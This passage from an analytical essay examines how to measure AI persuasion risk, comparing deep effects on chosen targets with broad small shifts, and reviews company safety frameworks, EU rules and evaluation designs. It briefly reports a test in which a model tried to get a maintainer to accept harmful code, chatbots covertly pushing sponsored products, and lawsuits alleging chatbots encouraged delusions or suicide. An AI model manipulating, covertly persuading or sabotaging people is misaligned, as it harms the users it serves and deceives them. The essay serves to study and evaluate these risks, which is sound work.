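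Pooling only published successes would give a more precise estimate that is still exaggerated. This is a reason to pool only complete sets of experiments. Tappin and colleagues had every test in their archive, including the failures, and Coppock and colleagues reported all of theirs.

The largest AI persuasion experiments have enough participants to detect their main effects. Detecting a 9-point effect takes only about 120 people per group, and the 2025 British policy study had 76,977 participants. There is more reason to doubt a surprising effect in a small subgroup, or a large effect from a brief remark in a study with a few hundred participants.

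### What a null result leaves open

The evidence on AI persuasion is mostly about depth, partly because depth is much cheaper to measure. At $5 per response, a student could pay for a study that detects a 10-point shift, while one that detects a 0.1-point shift would cost nearly $10 million. Researchers who want a clear result also have good reason to test a strong treatment. When one retailer in Lewis and Rao's data raised its advertising spending from $0.11 to $0.39 per person, the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. The equivalent in AI research is to test a nine-minute conversation instead of a passing remark. Researchers can divide the result by nine to find the effect of one minute only if the effect is proportional to the conversation's length.

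The lack of studies showing broad, shallow influence is weak evidence that such influence doesn't exist, because researchers would have struggled to detect it even if it did. But the difficulty of detecting it doesn't make it likely, and someone who claims that an effect is real but too small to measure needs some other reason to believe in it.

When a study finds no significant effect, the useful number is the largest effect that its confidence interval allows. Lewis and Rao describe an experiment in which economists switched off eBay's search advertising in some regions, which cost eBay tens of millions of dollars. The economists estimated that the advertisements produced 0.44% of sales, with an interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. The central estimate implies that eBay lost 68% of the money it spent, while the top of the interval implies a profit of 16%. The experiment therefore found no significant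 effect, but it did not prove that the advertisements were unprofitable.

For an AI system, researchers should multiply the top of the interval by the size of the audience. Suppose a study of an assistant with 700 million users estimates an average shift of zero, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.3 points. That result rules out a deep average effect, but not a total shift as large as moving 21 million people by 10 points. To narrow the interval to 0.1 points on either side, researchers would need about 480,000 people per group, or about 91,000 with an index as stable as the one on abortion. Few academic teams could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

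## Which harms depend on depth and which on breadth

The right measure depends on how a change in belief leads to harm. A shift of 0.1 points is useless to a fraudster who needs a finance director to approve a payment, but it could decide a tied election. Most of the harms people fear from AI persuasion follow one of the three routes in this table.

| Threat model | What has to happen | Measure that predicts the harm |
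|---|---|---|
| Chosen target | One particular person takes a harmful step | Tail probability for that person |
| Wide net | Anybody among thousands of people takes it | Tail probability × number of attempts |
| Small shifts | Many people each move slightly | Total shift |

*Tail probability* is the chance that a person moves far enough to take the harmful step, such as transferring money or signing a contract. The name refers to the tail of a distribution, the end that contains the few largest shifts.

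### One chosen person

Suppose an official will approve a supplier only if their confidence in it rises by 40 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The table shows how often three imaginary systems would produce a rise that large if individual shifts follow a bell curve.

| System | Average shift | Standard deviation of individual shifts | Share of people who move at least 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0.02% |
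| B | 10 | 10 | 0.13% |
| C | 5 | 15 | 0.98% |

Doubling the average shift makes success about six times as likely, while widening the spread by half makes it about 40 times as likely. A test that ranked the systems by their averages would put B first, even though C is about seven times as likely to move the official. Real conversations can also differ this way. In the conspiracy experiments, debunking and bunking had nearly the same average effect, but more than twice as many people moved at least 40 points after debunking as after bunking.

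Even an accurate tail probability from an experiment would be only a rough guide to how one official would respond. Officials and executives may have had training against fraud, and they have colleagues who can ask questions. But an attacker can study them for months and pose as somebody they trust, which no survey experiment allows.

Many frauds also depend on the victim having a false belief about who is on the phone, rather than a new opinion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative. A model's score for persuading people about tuition fees would be weak evidence of how well it could deceive someone this way.

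An organisation can reduce the risk without making any of its staff harder to persuade. If a payment needs two approvals and an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each approver, the chance of deceiving both is 1%, provided they decide independently. If the second approver relies on the first one's word, the chance is closer to 10%.

In a test in July 2026, a model tried to get a software maintainer to accept harmful code. It needed only one person to agree, so the danger depended very little on how many people it could reach.

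### A few victims among thousands

An attacker who doesn't care which person gives in can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The attacker can expect about five successes, and would have an even chance of at least one after 693 attempts.

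Such an attack would barely change the average treatment effect. If five people each moved 60 points and the other 4,995 didn't move, the average shift would be 0.06 points. An experiment would need millions of participants to detect a shift that small, and a reader who saw the result would probably think the attack harmless.

The success rate p here is measured over everyone the attacker contacts, including those who ignore the message. If 1% reply and 10% of those who reply give in, p is 0.1%. An attacker who contacts 5,000 people would then have 50 conversations. The tuition chatbot cost 5 cents per conversation to run, so at that rate the AI would cost the attacker $2.50. A human fraudster could also manage 50 conversations, but not the 5,000 that would come from contacting half a million people.

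A success rate of 0.1% can mean that everybody has a 0.1% chance of giving in on each attempt, or that one person in a thousand is certain to give in and nobody else ever will. An attacker who tries 5,000 different people does equally well in both cases. But if the attacker tries the same person 5,000 times, the chance of success is 99.3% in the first case and only 0.1% in the second. An evaluator therefore can't use a success rate measured across many people to predict the result of repeated attempts on a chosen target, unless they know how much susceptibility varies between people.

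The formula also leaves out people who report the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of producing a report that shuts the operation down. The chance of a success before the first report is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however many people are on the attacker's list. Quick reporting is therefore a good defence against attacks that target many people, but only if somebody collects the reports and acts on them.

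Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but there is limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Counting victims wouldn't be enough to measure AI's persuasive ability, because a system that succeeds in 0.1% of 5,000 attempts and one that succeeds in 10% of 50 attempts would both have five victims. The second system would be a hundred times as persuasive, and much more dangerous to a chosen target.

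The UK AI Security Institute has described state-linked actors who used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers. This is a good example of a harm that depends on breadth, because each actor needed to convince only one employer and could apply to many. Even if every firm rejects 99% of fake applicants, one who applies to 300 firms has a 95% chance of at least one offer.

### Rare harm without an attacker

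The same arithmetic applies when nobody intends any harm. In lawsuits filed in 2025 and 2026, families allege that chatbots encouraged relatives' delusions or suicide. If the allegations are true, an ordinary product had a very deep effect on a few of its many users. The number of people harmed would be the number of users multiplied by the probability of such an effect.

Among 700 million weekly users, a harm that affected one person in a million would affect 700 people, but it would be very hard to detect in an experiment. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research by the UK AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants in total. If a single trial of that size found no cases of a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000 at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which would be 21,000 people across 700 million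 users.

Researchers can look for earlier and more common signs instead. The institute's long-term trials found addiction-like patterns, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking AI, so the most forward companion isn't necessarily the riskiest. These trials are good evidence that attachment can develop, but they can't show how often it leads to self-harm. Lawsuits provide evidence about severe cases, but they don't give a rate either, because they leave out the conversations that went well.

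### Small shifts that add up

Suppose a campaign reaches 1 million of the 10 million voters in a two-candidate election and raises support for its candidate among them by 1 percentage point. The candidate gains 10,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points of the total vote. Those votes come from the rival, so the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 points. If those 10,000 people would otherwise have stayed at home, the margin would change by only about 0.1 points.

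Whether this changes the winner depends on how close the race is. If the margin without the campaign is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 points behind to 10 points ahead, the chance that the candidate would have lost by less than 0.2 points is 0.2 / 20, or 1%. A party that gained the same shift in 100 such races could expect to win one extra race. If it knew which races would finish within a point and campaigned only in those, the chance of changing the winner in each would be 0.2 / 2, or 10%.

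Other harms have no threshold and grow steadily with the total shift. If an assistant lowered vaccination by 0.1 percentage points among 100 million people, 100,000 fewer people would be vaccinated, and even a smaller drop would do some damage. The comparison of COVID-19 headlines on Facebook concerned a harm of this type, so it made sense to rank the headlines by multiplying their effects by their views.

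### What the British cases look like

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 46 of the 112 false items they studied had a substantial potential to cause specific harm. Some of these items had more than one possible outcome, making 58 outcomes in total, and the study recorded whom each could affect.

| Who could suffer the harm | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| One specific individual | 1 |
| Individuals who don't belong to a particular group, for example through scams or false health advice | 8 |
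| Members of a specific group or community, for example through abuse | 10 |
| A large part or the whole of society, for example through unrest or changed political attitudes | 39 |

Two thirds of the outcomes are broad. But the items came from a charity that checks claims circulating in public, so the sample would almost never include a private call to a finance director. Its single outcome for a specific individual is therefore not evidence that attacks on chosen targets are rare. The fact-checkers were also certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 items and almost certain in another 13, so the sample is partly a record of ordinary disinformation.

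The study also shows that belief alone often isn't enough to cause harm. In about six cases, the researchers found little potential for harm because the people who believed the claim lacked the means or motivation to act on it. For example, someone can be completely convinced of a false story about a foreign war but be unable to do anything about it. Neither a tail probability for belief nor a total shift in opinion would predict harm in those cases, so it is better to measure behaviour where possible.

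Some influence operations combine two of the threat models. The Iranian campaign that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists only had to deceive the editors who accepted the articles, and it could try as many editors as it liked. The outlets then provided the readers. An operation like this rates higher on the Breakout Scale for reaching the press, but the scale doesn't distinguish between fooling one careful editor and trying hundreds to find the most careless.

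### The thresholds that companies set

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

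This threshold requires both depth and severe harm. Breadth can add to the severity but can't replace depth. An assistant that moved 700 million people by 0.1 points would produce a very large total shift, but its effect on each user would be too small to call substantial. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as posing an acceptable level of risk. It considers the size of a release mainly when assessing the remaining risk from a model that has crossed a threshold.

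It is less clear how the threshold would apply to a model that targets many people but rarely succeeds. A model that deceives one person in a thousand has a substantial effect on that person, but Google would have to decide whether such a low success rate is systematic. Google hasn't attached numbers to "substantial" or "systematic". It calls the threshold exploratory and expects it to change, which is reasonable given how new the research is, but for now two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it.

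Google also recommends weaker security for models that cross this threshold than for those that could automate AI research, because it says harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That is plausible for a campaign that takes months to shift public opinion, but it does not fit a fraud that succeeds in an afternoon. A single fraud, however, would rarely cause harm on a severe scale.

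OpenAI went further and removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main framework. The earlier version had a persuasion category, and its highest threshold, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act. This was an extreme measure of depth because it required a tail probability close to 100% for nearly every possible target. A model could have been very useful for fraud and still have fallen far short of it.

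In the current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
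4. The outcome is new, in the sense that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nothing feasible could remedy it.

OpenAI says it removed persuasion because persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and because many of its problems need solutions from society as a whole. The first reason is correct under OpenAI's own definitions. A scam that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. A manipulated election could do harm on that scale, but only through a long series of later decisions by other people. Campaigns could also buy mass persuasion well before 2021, and most shifts in opinion fade.

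But this only shows that persuasion falls outside a definition designed for catastrophes, not that the risk is small. Zvi objects to the removal more than to any other change in the document, and points out that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a research category, the label for risks it studies without yet setting thresholds. One form of persuasion is still included in the research category for long-range autonomy, which covers models that can carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". That covers some attacks on chosen targets, but not shifts in public opinion or scams that a person runs.

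OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the company does about persuasion instead. It gives its models rules of behaviour, restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI will monitor use of its models after release for signs of violations. These measures mostly target outsiders who break the rules. They are less suited to addressing a bias in the product itself, which could affect every user without anyone violating the terms of service, though OpenAI says it also studies such bias.

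OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation in a later document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. OpenAI now describes the risk in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which are mostly harms of breadth. The framework sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

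A good argument for that view is that a developer can only guess before release how many people will discuss politics with a model, but can count them afterwards. Counting conversations or banning accounts doesn't show how much anyone's views changed, though. To estimate the total shift, a developer would also need a comparison group, such as the one the ghost method provides. OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk also includes harm that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion in "a single incident", and a slow change in the views of millions of people isn't easy to describe as an incident.

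Neither company's thresholds therefore cover the small-shifts model. Google's would miss it because the shifts are too shallow, while OpenAI names the danger in one document but sets no level at which it would act.

### What European rules count

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29 in the Act's preamble describes such harm as including sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests.

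The European Commission explains in its guidelines that the distortion must be substantial and go beyond a minor influence. Investigators should normally ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group that the system targets. They don't have to show that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour, or wait for harm to happen if it is reasonably likely.

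The ban is therefore mainly about depth, and it can cover a very small number of deep effects. One of the guidelines' hypothetical examples is a well-being chatbot that leads certain users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The system falls under the ban even if its provider meant no harm and most users are fine. This seems to conflict with asking about the average person, since the average user of that chatbot would presumably rest and drink water. The Commission addresses this by letting investigators consider specific individuals when the average is hard to assess, for instance because the manipulation is personalised or affects vulnerable groups.

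A tiny shift among a whole electorate would be much harder to bring under the ban. Article 5 mentions harm to groups of people, which could arguably include an electorate, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added groups to prevent discriminatory effects, not to let investigators add up slight effects on individuals. The Commission also treats harm to society as something that may compound physical, psychological, financial or economic harm in some cases. A shift of a fraction of a point per voter would fail the requirement of a substantial distortion, so the question of harm would not arise.

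The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, comes much closer to covering both measures. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Targeting large populations concerns breadth, and targeting decision-makers concerns depth. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that manipulation is one of four risks developers must always assess under the code.

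The code also lists facts that a persuasion score omits. Developers have to consider how many people use a model, including through other companies' products, and whether a risk increases with the model's reach. They should also consider whether a few actors or events could cause a disproportionate impact, which is the danger in an attack on a chosen target. Their evaluations have to be rigorous, and the code mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show this. This standard is hard to meet for small shifts, because detecting them requires very large samples.

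However, the code doesn't specify which number developers should report or how high it may be. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could test the average effect on a few thousand participants and never calculate a tail probability or a total shift. The wide net also fits the definition slightly awkwardly, because a scammer targets a large population only to find a few victims, who are rarely high-stakes decision-makers. The definition probably covers this, but an assessment of changes in public opinion would miss it.

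The code's rules on reporting serious incidents also favour depth. A developer that learns its model led to somebody's death has 10 days to report it, or 15 days for serious harm to a person's health or to property. The 15-day limit also applies to infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, which might include a manipulated election. But the rules depend on an identifiable event, such as a death, and a slant that moves millions of people by a tenth of a point may never produce one that anybody would think to report.

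### Is slight harm to many people serious?

Akbulut and colleagues measured low-level harm in their experiments, partly because deliberately causing participants serious harm would be unethical. They also reasoned that slight harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society. This is sometimes plainly true, but "slight harm" can describe two different situations.

In the vaccination example, the average effect across 100 million people is slight, but 100,000 of them reversed their decision, and some of those may become seriously ill. A few people are therefore seriously harmed and the rest are not harmed at all, which is objectionable under any ordinary theory of harm.

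In the other situation, everyone does lose a little. If an assistant steered 100 million people towards a product that cost them $1 too much, the total loss would be $100 million, but no customer would suffer badly. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is as bad as taking $1 million from each of 100 people. The total loss is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether one is worse.

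In an election, a voter who switches candidates because of an AI system may lose nothing personally. The harm, if there is any, is that the result no longer reflects what voters would have chosen without manipulation, which can affect people who never used the system.

### Do opposing persuaders cancel out?

The main objection to the small-shifts model is that a campaign's opponents can use AI too. If both sides reach the same voters equally often and argue equally well, the millions of small shifts they cause should roughly cancel out. Political campaigns have long competed this way without either side gaining a permanent advantage from a new medium.

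Some experiments support this. In the conspiracy study, a second chatbot more than reversed the effect of the first, at least immediately afterwards. In the 2024 American election experiment, vote choice moved 2.1 points towards Harris among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot and 1.4 points towards Trump among those who talked with the pro-Trump one. If equal numbers of voters had used each, the net movement would have been (2.1 − 1.4) / 2, or 0.35 points towards Harris, which is a fifth of the average movement of 1.75 points. These changes were measured without a control group and the gap between them could be chance, but they suggest that most of the effect would cancel out.

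Even if two sides cancel most of each other's effect, what remains may decide a close race. Suppose one side moves 10% of voters by 1 percentage point and the other moves 8% of voters equally far in the opposite direction. Vote share then changes by 0.02 points and the margin by 0.04, which is 4,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. Races that close are rare, so cancellation greatly reduces the expected harm without removing it.

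The objection's bigger weakness is that it assumes the two sides are about equal. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, so even two large parties can be unequal. A lean in a popular assistant would have no natural opponent. Rival campaigns can't put their own arguments into the assistant's answers and may not know the lean exists. Other assistants may not offset it either, since their models can easily lean the same way.

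To cancel out, opposing efforts also have to reach the same people in time. A correction that arrives the day after polling can't change a vote. If supporters of each party use an assistant that agrees with them, and the two groups shift 5 points in opposite directions, the national average stays the same but the groups end up 10 points further apart. In a constituency system, a gain in one place and an equal loss in another cancel out in the national vote, but each can still change who wins a seat.

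The objection doesn't apply to the other two threat models. Someone who loses their savings to a scam doesn't get the money back when a different chatbot talks another person out of a bad investment. A warning helps prevent the loss if it reaches the victim before they pay, but it has to work for each person separately.

The objection is therefore strong for open campaigning in a contested election and weak for a lean that only one company controls. For an election, researchers need the difference between the two sides' total shifts, which is harder to measure than either shift alone. If they knew each side's effect on the average voter to within 0.1 points, and the two estimates were independent, they would know the difference only to within about 0.14 points, which is seven times the 0.02-point change in vote share in the example above.

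## Designing an evaluation that reports both

The three threat models depend on different quantities, so a single persuasion score leaves some of them out. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a short profile instead. The table lists what the profile would contain and how much of it a developer can find out before release.

| Entry | What to report | What a developer can learn before release |
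|---|---|---|
| Take-up | Share of people offered a conversation who engage with it | A rough figure, from a trial in which people can refuse |
| Exposures | How many conversations each participant has | Little, until people use the system for weeks |
| Mean shift | Average change in belief and in behaviour among those who took part | A good estimate |
| Share past a threshold | Percentage who move far enough to matter, compared with a control group | A good estimate, unless the share is tiny |
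| Persistence | Fraction of the shift left after a month or more | A good estimate, if the developer waits |
| Onward spread | How many others each persuaded person persuades | Almost nothing |
| Audience | Number of people who could receive the offer | A guess, based on the planned release |
| Cost | Spending per conversation, including recruitment | The cost of running the model, but not of finding people |

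An evaluation should report effects on belief and behaviour separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that these effects were uncorrelated across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Evaluators also shouldn't assume that every shift fades. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short chats changed how harshly people judged breaches of moral norms, and the effect was larger two weeks later.

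Most of the entries multiply into a total:

total lasting shift = people offered × take-up × mean shift × persistence × 1 / (1 − R)

R is the onward spread. The mean shift should be averaged over however many conversations participants actually have, so that it accounts for the number of exposures. Suppose a campaign offers a chat to a million people, 2% accept, those who accept move by 10 points on average, 40% of that shift lasts, and R is 0.2. The total lasting shift is 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 × 1.25, or 100,000 points. If the campaign cost $50,000, each lasting point cost 50 cents.

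A laboratory can measure the mean shift and the persistence, which here come to 4 lasting points per participant. The other terms multiply this by 25,000, so most of the total depends on numbers that a developer can only roughly estimate or guess before release.

### Two models that change places

In a hypothetical comparison, model X moves participants by 12 points and has a take-up of 1%, while model Y moves them by 3 points and has a take-up of 8%. For the last two rows of the table, individual shifts are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

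| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift per participant | 12 points | 3 points |
| Take-up | 1% | 8% |
| Average shift per person invited | 0.12 points | 0.24 points |
| Participants who move at least 30 points | 3.6% | 0.35% |
| People who move at least 30 points, per 100,000 invited | 36 | 28 |

A depth test would rank X far above Y, but Y has twice the total effect on a population. X would need a take-up of 2% to match it. For a single chosen target who has to read the messages, such as an official who handles applications, X is about ten times as likely to produce a 30-point shift. A fraudster who contacts everyone and needs only a few victims would find the two models almost equally useful. None of these rankings is more correct than the others, and readers can work out all of them from the first two rows and the spread of individual shifts.

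### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose the true take-up could be half or twice the estimate, and the true persistence a third or three times the estimate. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in their product is:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.7

This is less than 2 × 3 = 6 because the two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. But if the estimated total is 100,000 points, the true total could still be anywhere from about 27,000 to 370,000. The twofold gap between X and Y would be well within that error if researchers had tested the two models separately.

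Testing both models in one trial makes their total effects much easier to compare. If the audience size is unknown but the same for X and Y, it cancels out when researchers divide one total by the other. They may then conclude with some confidence that Y has the larger total effect, even if they have little idea how large either total is.

Evaluators should spend their money on the most uncertain entry. In the example, reducing the uncertainty of a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 cuts the combined uncertainty to a factor of about 2.2, while removing the uncertainty of a factor of 2 would only cut it to 3. For most AI systems, the most uncertain entries are take-up, repeated exposure and onward spread, so another large experiment on depth would hardly narrow the range for the total.

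### Assigned conversations

The standard survey experiment measures the mean shift, the share of participants past a threshold and, with a follow-up, how well the shift persists. All three cover only people who agreed to sit through the conversation.

Asking for a rating after every message adds a rough response curve with little extra effort. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, did this with GPT-5 as the persuader. An algorithm sorted 84 people into two groups. On a 0 to 100 scale, 44 people ended up about 4 points closer to the AI's position, and 40 ended up about 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. An algorithm set to find two groups will always find two, and the sample is small, so this is weak evidence that people come in two types. The ratings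 do suggest that later turns may add much less than earlier ones. Repeated questions can also change the answers, so some participants should give ratings only at the start and the end.

### Conversations that people can refuse

In an optional-conversation arm (a group given the same treatment), participants can decline the chat or leave it at any point, and they are paid the same regardless. Everyone answers the final survey. This arm measures take-up, and comparing everyone in it with people who received no offer gives the average shift per person invited.

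That average is worth measuring directly, because multiplying take-up by the shift from an assigned conversation can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 20% of people would accept the offer, and the chatbot would move them by 4 points but everyone else by 12. An assigned conversation would then move people by 10.4 points on average, and multiplying gives 20% × 10.4, or 2.1 points per person invited. The true figure is 20% × 4, or 0.8. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't opt into their conversations might respond differently from those who did.

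Political scientists have faced the same problem with partisan news. *Persuading the Enemy* (2019) combines free choice and forced exposure in one experiment, so researchers can estimate a programme's effect separately for people who would choose it and people who wouldn't. The two kinds of people responded differently, according to Neuroscience News' *Does cable news shape your views?* An AI version would ask everyone whether they wanted to talk with the chatbot, then let a random group choose freely and assign the rest to a persuasive or a neutral chat. The free-choice group would also show how often people do what they said they would.

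Researchers have to randomise even people who strongly prefer one treatment. Some trials give these people the treatment they want and randomise only the rest. This can make recruitment easier, but *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) points out that the average effect then applies only to people with mild preferences. For a persuasive chatbot, that would leave out both its most willing users and the people who would never use it.

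Some people will refuse a conversation they are assigned to have. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) gives a way to account for this among people who stated the same preference. Researchers take the difference in average outcome between those assigned to chat and those assigned to skip it, then divide by the share of the first group who chatted. For example, if assignment to chat raises the average by 1.5 points among people who had said they would rather skip it, and a quarter of those assigned to chat do so, the effect on that quarter is 1.5 / 0.25, or 6 points. The method fails if being asked to chat changes the views of people who refuse.

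### Weeks of ordinary use

Only a longer study can show how many times people are exposed and whether they come back. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, because AI's advantage shrinks over time, its real-world effect may depend on how often people talk with it. In a study of ordinary use, software should log every time the chatbot argued for its side, because without that log a small average shift is as ambiguous as Kalla's eight-week result.

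The subject should also come up naturally in whatever participants are doing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) built persuasion into a shopping task. When a chatbot promoted sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% when the products had prominent places in search results. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, 40.7% did. When offered cash instead, participants valued the products they had picked at least as much as shoppers without a persuasive chatbot did. The study shows that covert persuasion can have a large effect when the conversation is already about the choice. This doesn't contradict Kalla's result, because people probably care less about which product they buy than about economic policy.

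### A person or an advertisement in the same channel

A baseline arm shows whether an AI's effect is new or just what any competent campaign would achieve. The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments typed into the same chat window as the AI, so differences in channel can't explain the gap between them. A campaign video is a less exact comparison but still useful for deciding how to spend a campaign budget, because the chatbot would replace the video.

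Testing several models in one experiment also lets evaluators rank them, though the ranking is often imprecise. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the tuition policy by 22.4 percentage points, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8, with standard errors of about 1.3 or 1.4 points. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were effectively tied, and their order depended on the instructions. Across both issues, GPT-4.1 did better than Grok 4 when told simply to persuade (17.1 against 14.8) and worse when told to persuade with information (12.7 against 15.6). A determined campaign would try several instructions and keep the best one, so evaluators should do the same. They should then test the winner on new participants, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck.

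### Simulated people as a cheap screen

An experiment with people takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A cheaper alternative is to have a second language model play the person and report its opinion before and after the conversation. Readers need to check which kind of test produced a figure. In the attitude-reversal test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ten models had success rates from 82.2% to 98.8%, but the target was another language model, and any movement towards the persuader's side counted as a success. The researchers conclude from the high rates that language models are inclined to comply, and they attribute this to training that rewards pleasing the user. The rates therefore reflect how easily the target model is swayed as well as how persuasive the ten models are.

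The models' ranking also changed between tests. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten models in that test but the highest, 94.4%, in a second test that measured whether the models could change a simulated voter's decision.

Moore and colleagues show that simulated people can respond unrealistically to persuasion. They included a persuader that only repeated one sentence saying that a claim was true or false. In one conversation, this moved a simulated person's belief from about 3 to 92 out of 100, while GPT-5's real arguments hardly moved it. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the repeater came second with an ordinary simulated person and first with one whose instructions described how its beliefs were connected. With a third kind, which used a Bayesian network to update a set of linked beliefs after each message, the repeater came last, as it should.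 But the Bayesian version matched real participants' final beliefs only slightly better than the other two, with an average error of 14.3 points compared with 14.5.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with posters on a Reddit forum who mark the replies that changed their minds. In each of 3,016 pairs of replies, one had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models judged between 41% and 46% of the replies wrongly, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Their judgments also matched one another considerably more closely than they matched the posters', so averaging several simulators wouldn't remove the error. Predicting a single stranger's reaction is hard, and a simulator that fails at it might still estimate an average effect reasonably well, but that needs to be checked against experiments on people before anyone relies on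 it.

Simulated targets are still worth using as a screen. They can show whether a model will argue for a position at all, and they may catch a sudden change between two versions of it. Evaluators should always include the one-sentence repeater, and discard any simulator that rates it as persuasive as a frontier model. A model that scores low should still be tested on people, because one of the eight simulators rejected about 62% of the replies that had changed a real person's mind. Simulators also have nothing competing for their attention, so they can't show how many real people would have ignored the message. Gausen argues that automated tests can detect a persuasive argument, but that its effect depends on who reads it and what they already thought, which is why the UK AI Security Institute relies on randomised trials with people.

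### Does reach belong to the model?

Many evaluators would object that take-up and audience depend on whoever deploys a model. They would be right about audience size and cost, since a campaign sets its own budget and a platform decides who sees an offer. A developer should therefore report those entries as scenarios, such as a campaign with $100,000 to spend or a release to every user of an assistant. The objection is also mostly right about the first acceptance, because people accept or refuse before the model has written anything, unless the model also wrote the invitation.

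How well an AI holds people's attention after they accept an invitation to talk depends partly on the model. Participants in the 2026 experiments could leave after the second turn. They stayed for an average of 4.7 turns with the coached debaters and 6.4 turns with an AI that wrote about as briefly and slightly faster. The platform and payment were the same, so a deployer's choices can't explain the difference. In the Institute's long-term trials, attachment depended on how relationship-seeking the AI was, which a developer can adjust. Evaluators can isolate the model's effect by changing only the model and keeping the invitation, topic and payment fixed. X and Y would then need two figures each, one for how many people accept and one for how long they stay or how often they return.

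### What a composite score hides

Someone who sees only "100,000 points" can't tell whether the figure comes from a careful trial or from a guess about onward spread. That is a good reason to print the whole profile beside the total, with a range for each entry, but not to report depth alone. Anyone who uses a depth score to judge the danger to an election is also multiplying, under the unstated assumptions that take-up is 100% and the effect doesn't fade.

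A harder problem is that the entries affect one another, so their product can be wrong even if each entry is accurate. The people who accept an offer may be unusually easy or hard to persuade, and those who change their minds most may be the ones who come back. Evaluators can check part of the multiplication against the average shift per person invited, measured in the optional arm. If the two differ, evaluators should trust the direct measurement.

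### The ethics of long covert studies

A long covert study changes people's views on real questions without their knowledge, and some of the changes may last. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for consent in general terms. They could tell participants that the assistant will sometimes argue for a position, without saying when or on which subject.

A study that obtains consent will probably understate the effect of covert persuasion, because warning people makes them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. In the shopping task, labelling the sponsored products and warning participants about them lowered the share who chose one from 61.2% to 55.5%. A short experiment that compares warned and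 unwarned participants can estimate the size of the understatement, so researchers don't have to leave people uninformed for weeks.

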